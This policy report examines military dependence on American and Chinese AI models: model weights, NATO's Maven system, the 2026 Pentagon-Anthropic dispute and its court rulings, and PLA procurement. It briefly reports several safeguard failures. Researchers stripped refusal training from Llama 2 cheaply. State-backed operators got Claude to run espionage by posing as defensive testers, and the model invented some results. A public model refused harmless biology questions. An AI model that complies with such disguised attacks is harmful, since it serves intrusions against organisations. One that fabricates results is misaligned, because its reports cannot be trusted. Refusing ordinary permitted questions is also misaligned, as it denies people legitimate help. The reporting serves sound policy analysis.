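# Military dependence on American and Chinese AI models, and what middle powers can do with their own

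## What armed forces use AI models for, and why two countries make the best ones

Armed forces have begun to use general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, for much of the reading, drafting and checking done in a military headquarters, and for attacking and defending computer networks. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. A defence ministry in any other country has to get the best models from abroad, on terms that a foreign company or its government can change. The ministry's exposure to such changes depends a good deal on what a model physically is and who holds the copy.

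### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn one text into another. Training is the search for the right weights. The developer feeds the program an enormous quantity of text, the program predicts what comes next, and after each batch of predictions a procedure adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved those predictions. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the figures for A.X K1, a model that South Korea's SK Telecom trained this way. The model has 519 billion weights. SK Telecom trained it on about 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days.

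Running a trained model (inference) takes far less computing power than training it. The weights have to fit into the chips' memory, and the chips then do a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each word of the answer. At one byte per weight, A.X K1 fills about 519 gigabytes. The chips SK Telecom used hold about 140 gigabytes each, so four can hold the model, not counting working memory. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*), so by the same calculation it needs at least twenty. The research group Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI chips*, puts the 2022 launch price of a chip in the same family at $34,000, so one working copy of Kimi K3 would need roughly $700,000 of chips. Thousands of simultaneous users would need many copies, but a defence ministry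 can afford this, whereas frontier projects take tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers usually send their requests to computers run by the developer or a partner cloud company. The developer sets a usage policy and can enforce it, alter the model or close a customer's account. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Once released, the weights "cannot be recalled", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A state that downloads them can run the model on computers under its own physical and legal control (domestic hosting). Its copy will keep working whatever the developer does, but will stay the same unless the state improves it.

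Users who hold a model's weights can also change how it behaves. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, reviews a series of experiments in which researchers removed that training. In one of them, Lermen and colleagues removed it from a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. An army that needs a model to discuss explosives frankly may welcome this, though its enemies can do the same to the same model.

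### One request and the layers beneath it

Suppose a staff officer at NATO's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium, wants to know how much fuel a friendly brigade has left. The officer types the question into the NATO Maven Smart System, a version of the software that the American company Palantir built to combine battlefield data and help staff find and rank targets. When NATO bought the system, Breaking Defense (2025) mentioned a friendly unit's supply status as one of the things users could look up. Previously, answering such a question could take hours or days of searching through incompatible databases.

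The integrating software uses an ontology, a common scheme for classifying records from different nations' systems. It finds the relevant entries, leaves out those the officer has no clearance to see, and passes the rest to a language model, which writes the answer. Palantir wrote this software, but NATO's officers deny that this gives the company control of it. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs the alliance's Maven task force, said in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that NATO owns the data, the servers and the data centre and controls every update. This is a fair answer to fears that Palantir could read the data or switch the system off from America, but it leaves open who would write the next version if Palantir stopped.

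NATO has deployed two AI models, Mistral Small from the French company Mistral and Meta's Llama, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research* (Gustave, 2026), a set of slides by the headquarters' chief data officer. Neither is a frontier model. The Maven system can take any AI model, and the alliance plans to add others, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). Both current models come from open-weight families, so NATO can keep its own copies, which Mistral and Meta cannot take back. If the software used a closed frontier model instead, officers would get answers only as long as the developer and its government allowed it.

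AI models run in data centres. NATO has its own, but most users of AI rent space in someone else's. By the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

Owning the building helps less with the bottom layer, the chips. Nvidia, another American company, designed the chips that provide about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. But one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC relies on Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States for high-speed memory, and on ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of machines that can print the finest circuits. The AI chips in any servers NATO runs almost certainly came through this supply chain.

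These layers fail at very different speeds. A closed model can become unavailable within days, as two of Anthropic's did in June 2026 after an order from the US Commerce Department. Software that stops receiving updates degrades more slowly. A chip embargo doesn't affect chips already installed, but becomes a problem when the owner needs to add more or replace them.

### Five military uses

Most military AI consists of narrow systems that do one task, such as spotting vehicles in drone footage or steering a drone when its radio link fails. Counts of "military AI" usually combine these with general-purpose models. The *Global Military AI Tracker*, for example, showed documented activity in all 73 countries on its list in June 2026, excluding the United States and China. But its compilers add any country with such activity, which partly explains why every listed country has some, and much of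 the activity they record involves narrow systems. Armed forces have been using general-purpose models for less time, and five uses stand out.

Sorting intelligence is the most natural military use of AI models, since it consists largely of reading. Gustave's slides begin with the complaint that analysts take too long to read reports and assemble the enemy's order of battle, the list of its units, their equipment and how they are organized. In NATO's workflow, a model picks out the people, places and objects in raw reports and suggests how they relate. The software then turns the suggestions into a web of linked records, which staff use to build the enemy force for wargames and simulations.

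The proposed uses of AI models in planning go further than the reported ones. David, in Defence iQ's *Warfighting at Machine Speed*, describes the goal of a "Digital Staff Officer" that would combine sensor, intelligence and supply data and offer a commander several courses of action, each with its likely knock-on effects. After NATO's exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, the commander of the NATO Joint Warfare Centre said that Maven had automated part of the scripting and the responses of the opposing force.

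Targeting support means gathering and organizing the information people use to decide what to strike. David's colleague Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke gave SIGNAL Media an example. When a member state supplies a commercial satellite image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can tag the image so that it never appears in the targeting workflow. The integrating software enforces this with an ordinary rule that doesn't rely on the model's intelligence. Accounts of "AI targeting" often fail to distinguish the model from the software around it. The distinction matters for dependence because a state can replace a model much more easily than it can rebuild the surrounding system.

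The best-documented case of a model doing the work itself comes from cyber operations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign run through its model Claude by a group that it judged, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators got the model to take part by presenting the work as defensive security tests, and used it for an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. The model searched for weak points, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's reports by hand because it sometimes invented results. Models have since improved quickly. In tests published in July 2026, the strongest closed models completed an attack on a simulated company network in six or seven out of ten attempts. The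 same attack would take a human expert about twenty hours.

Defenders use the same skill. Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws on its own in every major operating system and browser. A state with early access to such a model can patch its networks before others learn of the flaws, while other states have to wait to be told about them.

Logistics is less dramatic and probably closer to daily use. Gustave contrasts analysts who spend hours cleaning spreadsheets with a model that reads field reports and updates a unit's fuel and ammunition figures by itself, converting gallons to litres and catching tanks counted in two reports. The comparison illustrates what is possible but does not prove that any unit works this way yet.

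NATO can at least try to use small models on its own servers to read reports and reconcile fuel figures. But in cyber work, a defender's model has to keep up with the attacker's, so this is the use where the origin of frontier models matters most.

### How concentrated the frontier is

Policy papers, including one from CNAS, often say that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and deploy frontier AI. The figure comes from a 2025 count of large AI computer clusters, described in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%. A newer estimate by Epoch AI, based on customs records and data on domestic chip production, is lower. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China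 makes itself. The methods differ too much for the two results to show a decline, but "more than four-fifths" is now a safer phrase than "90%".

The Chinese share is also the less certain part of either estimate. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. China's own production does not fill the gap, as Huawei, its main chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of high-speed memory and to older manufacturing processes, both of which result from US and allied controls on exports to China.

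Model rankings are even more lopsided. Companies in the two countries developed nearly all of the top-ranked models, according to the August 2026 update of the CNAS index, which relies on a public leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers. Popularity with users is a weak guide to military value, but test results are similar. In September 2026 the three highest scores in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other countries do somewhat better on a looser measure. Of the models that Epoch AI classed as notable in 2025, the United States produced 59, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

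The leading American models are much more likely to be closed than the leading Chinese ones. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private, although other American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, favour open release. Chinese companies tend to publish their weights. Moonshot and Alibaba now lead the world in releasing open-weight models, as Woodward and Rogoyski observe, and the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills in October 2026 came from another Chinese company, Z.ai. These models trail the closed leaders by some months. Open release matters a great deal to third countries, because Washington can cut off access to the best American models, while Beijing cannot take back weights that are already on a foreign server. It could only stop Chinese companies from publishing new ones.

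### Why others do not catch up

The first barrier to making the best models is money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold. The two rates are consistent, since chips deliver about 49% more computing per dollar each year and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over five. Other estimates of cost growth are lower. An older Epoch AI study found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run and finds only a tenfold rise since GPT-4 in 2023, or about a doubling each year, but it covers only models with published cost estimates and so may miss the most expensive ones. The difference matters greatly to a government drawing up a budget, because over three years the entry price would rise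 eightfold if it doubled annually and 43-fold if it grew 3.5-fold annually.

Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. No public budget outside the United States and China is on this scale. The European Union's programme for AI "gigafactories" totals 30 billion euros, including 20 billion that private investors have yet to contribute.

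Electricity made up only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4, according to Epoch AI's older study, so almost any state could pay for it, but securing the supply is harder. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take around two years to build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if recent trends continue, the leading system of 2030 will need nine gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. China is better placed to supply this power than its share of chips would suggest. JPMorganChase counts the country's vast energy infrastructure among its main strengths, along with its large pool of engineers.

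The last constraint, and the hardest to measure, is people and their know-how. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs in the same study. Their knowledge comes mostly from failed experiments. Epoch AI explains that the training run for a named model follows a long and expensive period in which a company tests ideas at small scale, produces artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. A rival that learns which ideas worked can skip much of this and get a similar result at a fraction of the cost. That probably helps explain how Chinese developers stay close with so much less computing power. Other countries may be able to follow in the same way, but only at a distance, since somebody else has to discover which ideas work first.

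The United States and China also depend on foreign suppliers. American companies design the chips but rely on Taiwan to make them, the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and South Korea for much of the memory. Japan and Europe provide wafers, optics and other materials. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a semiconductor supply shock. CNAS concludes that no country fully controls what goes into a frontier system. But supplying parts does not give a country its own model. If the Dutch company ASML stopped its deliveries, American and Chinese models already in service would keep running, and the Dutch armed forces would be no closer to having one.

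### Producer states and middle powers

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" because they host the developers of frontier models, and call all other countries "dependent states". A middle power is a dependent state with real economic and military weight, such as France, South Korea or Japan. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition based on influence over markets and rules, which includes Kenya and Nigeria. The narrower definition is more useful for military questions.

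France and Canada are borderline cases, because Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere both train their own general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues class them as middle powers using a threshold from Californian law, which counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put both companies below that. But the threshold is fixed, while the computation used to train the leading models grows about fivefold a year, so Mistral could cross it and be further behind than it is today.

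Mistral's models are better described as second-tier national models, meaning capable general-purpose models from a middle power that are behind the frontier but good enough for serious work. Another is A.X K1, which SK Telecom built from scratch in South Korea and released with published weights, with the stated aim of relying less on foreign closed models. Its developers trained it on at most 1,536 American-designed chips, while the largest AI data centre in the United States has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million.

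## How the US armed forces depend on a few American companies

The US armed forces buy frontier models from companies, much as a foreign defence ministry would. In 2026 they spent about seven months removing one supplier's model from their systems after a dispute over contract terms. The dispute went to court, which left an unusually good public record of how a military gets a closed model, what the developer can still do to it afterwards, and how long it takes to replace.

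### How the Pentagon buys a model

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. In March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

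OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had Pentagon contracts, but for a long time Anthropic was the only company on classified systems. xAI became the second company approved for classified work only in the last week of February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, has since called it a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

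Claude Gov was a closed model, but it did not run under Anthropic's control. Anthropic handed a finished model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The Pentagon and the cloud company hosting the model tested it on prompts that resembled real tasks and compared its answers with human ones. Once the Pentagon approved it for use, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A built-in monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores. An upgrade meant training a new model and repeating the tests.

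So the developer of this closed model had no way to switch it off. The contract included a usage policy, but the developer could not enforce it technically. Its other controls were any refusals it had trained into the weights and the choice of whether to supply the next model.

Many officers use the model through an integrator, a company that builds it into larger software. Palantir is the integrator for Maven, and its engineers had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude, according to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, a Reuters report from March 2026. A workflow is a fixed series of steps in which the software uses the model, for example to summarise a report and then extract the locations. Instructions tuned to one model can produce different results with another, so replacing the model means rewriting and retesting them, though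 the databases, maps and access rules can stay as they are.

Palantir, Maven's integrator, is harder to replace than Anthropic. In March 2026, while the Pentagon was dropping Anthropic but Maven still used Claude, it decided to make Maven a "program of record", a status that eases adoption across the armed forces, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The decision tied the Pentagon more closely to Palantir. Reuters put the potential value of Palantir's Maven-related contracts at more than $1 billion, at least five times the ceiling of Anthropic's agreement.

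### How the dispute unfolded

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions, but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

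On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into all the department's contracts for AI services. The order appears in a section on "responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On paper, the order left Michael little room to make an exception for Anthropic.

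Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

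The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for heavy users such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. At that moment Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of information bought from data brokers about Americans, including their movements, web browsing and finances.

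Talks continued after the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael wrote to Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close". They did not reach a deal, and on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon denied planning to use Claude for either contested purpose, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Michael told CBS News that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both, and added, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing."

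Accepting the restrictions would have made little practical difference to the Pentagon if they covered only things it would never do, but it objected to a company having any say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, made the argument more carefully. It said that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but may not embed itself in military systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because the terms of war should be set by people who answer to voters. Michael also had a practical complaint. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

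Anthropic based its case on what its product could do. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The reported last-minute offer illustrates his point about surveillance. If the government may lawfully buy location and browsing records, it can promise to stay within the law and still use a model to combine millions of them into personal profiles. Amodei also accepted that the military makes military decisions, said the company had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

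Michael has since described the restrictions more broadly, saying in a CNBC interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, the company insisted on restricting only two uses, both narrower than these.

Few people dispute that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. The lawsuits concern the penalties it added.

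### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, and the courts have split over them. The first applies when an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. She found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed to treat it as essential to national security, and officials were still discussing joint work on Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

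The second law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found motive irrelevant.

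The majority asked only whether the Pentagon's fear was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Both incidents look weaker in Lin's account. The only agency refusals she discusses were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had commented on the operation to a software vendor, and Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

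The third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. In her dissent, she warned that the government could now apply the label to any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. Lawyers writing in National Law Review argue that, on the majority's reading, a company could qualify for the label simply because it can push software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Most companies that sell closed models over the internet can do both.

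The ban stands for now, so the Pentagon may exclude Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but the ruling does not cover the rest of the federal government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

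### What replaced Claude

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Maven had moved "months ago", and its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations, as Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar listed the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

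These are claims by interested parties. Michael helped to bring about the ban, and Palantir sells the ability to switch models. Michael also says that Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than either, but he offers no measurements. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed GenAI.mil, which did not yet let users build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the new models. It seems safe to conclude that a rich customer with several domestic suppliers can replace a model in its main targeting software in about half a year. The cost of this replacement is not public.

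OpenAI, one of the new suppliers, has restrictions much like Anthropic's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the ban that he shared Anthropic's "red lines". In July 2026 OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet OpenAI had also agreed to allow any lawful use. The two commitments are compatible if the restrictions only restate existing law, which may be why the Pentagon could accept them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards agreed between OpenAI and the Pentagon as "safety theater". The effect of the weapons restriction depends largely on who decides whether a given use counts as directing a weapon.

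The removal was least complete in cyber operations. In April, weeks after the designation, the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. Michael told CNBC in May that the model was "a separate national security moment". Asked in November whether the Pentagon used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities" or for the things Anthropic refused to do, which left other uses open. In December Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available on Amazon's government cloud to approved public-sector security teams, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months, though Anthropic has not disclosed how serious they were or how many have been fixed. Washington could easily give up Anthropic where rival models were about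 as good, but was much less willing to do so where the company seemed to be ahead.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CNBC reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's models to support operations.

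Sankar has said that preparing 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that with Maven it now takes one person four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, the work per strike has fallen from about four hours to about 14 seconds. His figures may leave out checks by other staff, and he insists that the AI does not pick the targets. But if the figures are roughly right, the person running the software cannot examine each target in any depth, so errors in the underlying records have to be caught elsewhere.

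On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab after nobody caught an error about the school. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Counts differ, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

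Much is now known about how the school became a target. It stood on land that had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Walls separated the two by 2017, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But they recorded it in a system not connected to the main target database, which still listed the whole site as military. The targeting systems warned that some Iranian records were out of date. Senior commanders approved strikes anyway, three sources told CNN, and two of them said the reason was "expediency". The Pentagon had also cut its Central Command team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though it later refilled a few posts.

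AI's role is much less clear. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that overreliance on AI was one of several causes, but the Pentagon had not released its report by late September. "AI" could mean Maven's ranking of targets, the newer of the two target databases (which itself uses AI) or a language model that summarised the file. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude or any other general-purpose model handled the Minab record. Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had been involved, and that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not find out by itself. Any model, whoever made it, would have repeated the error if it had read only the main database.

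### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), which set rules for all national security agencies based on the lessons he drew from the dispute. Its central clause requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year.

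Trump also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. He allowed agencies to customise models or develop their own where commercial ones don't meet their needs, and ordered a plan for secure government computing facilities.

According to the facts in Lin's ruling, Claude Gov already met the requirement about disabling and changing a system, because Anthropic could not interfere with a running copy. The words "prevent use of" may also cover refusals trained into a model and perhaps usage policies, but they cannot be used to make a company build its next model for the Pentagon.

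The memorandum also bears on Michael's argument that existing policy made Anthropic's restrictions unnecessary, because in it Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite its directive on autonomy in weapons. The restrictions were valuable to Anthropic partly because a government can change its own policy whenever it likes, but needs the other party's consent to change a contract. The privacy group EPIC criticised the memorandum in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), saying that Trump had paid only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

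### Does a closed model give its maker a veto?

Retired Major General James Marks, who once commanded the US Army's intelligence school, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that the maker of a closed model can rewrite its policies or restrict access "overnight without warning". He writes that no commander would accept such a single point of failure in a weapon or a communications network, so the Pentagon should make more use of open-weight models that it can inspect, adapt and run itself. Other retired senior officers and former service secretaries filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the department, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials urged the full court to rehear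 the case, as Foretek reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

Marks is right about models that run on the developer's own computers, but Claude Gov did not run on them. His main example, the public model Fable 5 refusing harmless biology questions, does not fit the Pentagon's case either, because the Pentagon used a separate version and could test it before deployment. Testing will not find every refusal, and people could die if a model refuses an unforeseen request during an operation. The appeals court took this risk seriously, but the risk comes from how all such models are trained. An open-weight model can also refuse until its user retrains it.

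The developer's main power is to withhold future models. A frozen copy of Claude falls behind within months as rivals improve, and only Anthropic can supply its successor. Withholding that successor is more like declining to renew a contract than vetoing a particular operation, and it gives the customer time to react.

Having several suppliers weakens that power considerably, as the Pentagon has now demonstrated, but only as long as the suppliers do not all refuse the same thing. OpenAI's published limits resemble Anthropic's, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. If all three companies refused the same thing, the Pentagon would be left with xAI and open-weight models, whose lag behind the leading models would probably hurt most in cyber operations.

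Money gives the Pentagon limited leverage. A contract worth at most $100 million a year is small for a company that investors valued at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic would have hurt far more than losing such a contract, but Lin ruled that Hegseth had no authority to impose it.

The government's remaining option is to compel companies to cooperate. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did, so no court has decided whether the law can force a developer to remove a model's restrictions. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned technology companies that defying the military could end in nationalisation. The Commerce Department's June order showed how quickly the government can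 restrict a company's exports, but forcing a company to sell is harder. The government could probably seize existing weights. It would find it harder to make unwilling researchers train better ones, and many of them could find work elsewhere.

Even so, an American president can threaten a company based in the United States or turn to one of several others. An allied government that buys that company's model can do neither, and its supplier also has to obey the US government.

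## How China's armed forces use Chinese models

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are unlikely to have a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the PLA, like anyone else, can download a model and run it on its own computers without asking the developer. Outsiders know about the PLA's use of these models mainly from its procurement notices and from military researchers' papers and patents.

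### What PLA units ask for

When a PLA unit seeks an AI system through public procurement, it posts a request for proposals that describes the task and sometimes names the model. The winning bidder can be the model's developer, or a state arms company, university or private software firm that installs the model and connects it to the unit's data.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has done the most systematic work on these documents. Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US* summarises a study of suppliers for which CSET analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. CSET found 1,560 organisations that had won at least one contract and looked more closely at 338 repeat winners. Close to three-quarters of these repeat winners came from outside the traditional arms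 industry and reported no state ownership. That is a share of suppliers rather than of spending, so a small software firm counts as much as a giant state arms maker.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals from the same two years, covering command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. Both samples end in December 2024, a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the model that made Chinese open-weight AI famous. The samples are therefore better evidence about military AI in general than about language models.

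The best source on language models is *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by two of the same researchers, McFaul and Bresnick. They found PLA units asking for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key facts from documents, answer questions, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted DeepSeek in software to control a group of unmanned vehicles, and in a system for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province advertised for a cyber range (a practice network for hackers and defenders) that would use DeepSeek and other models for "intelligent attack".

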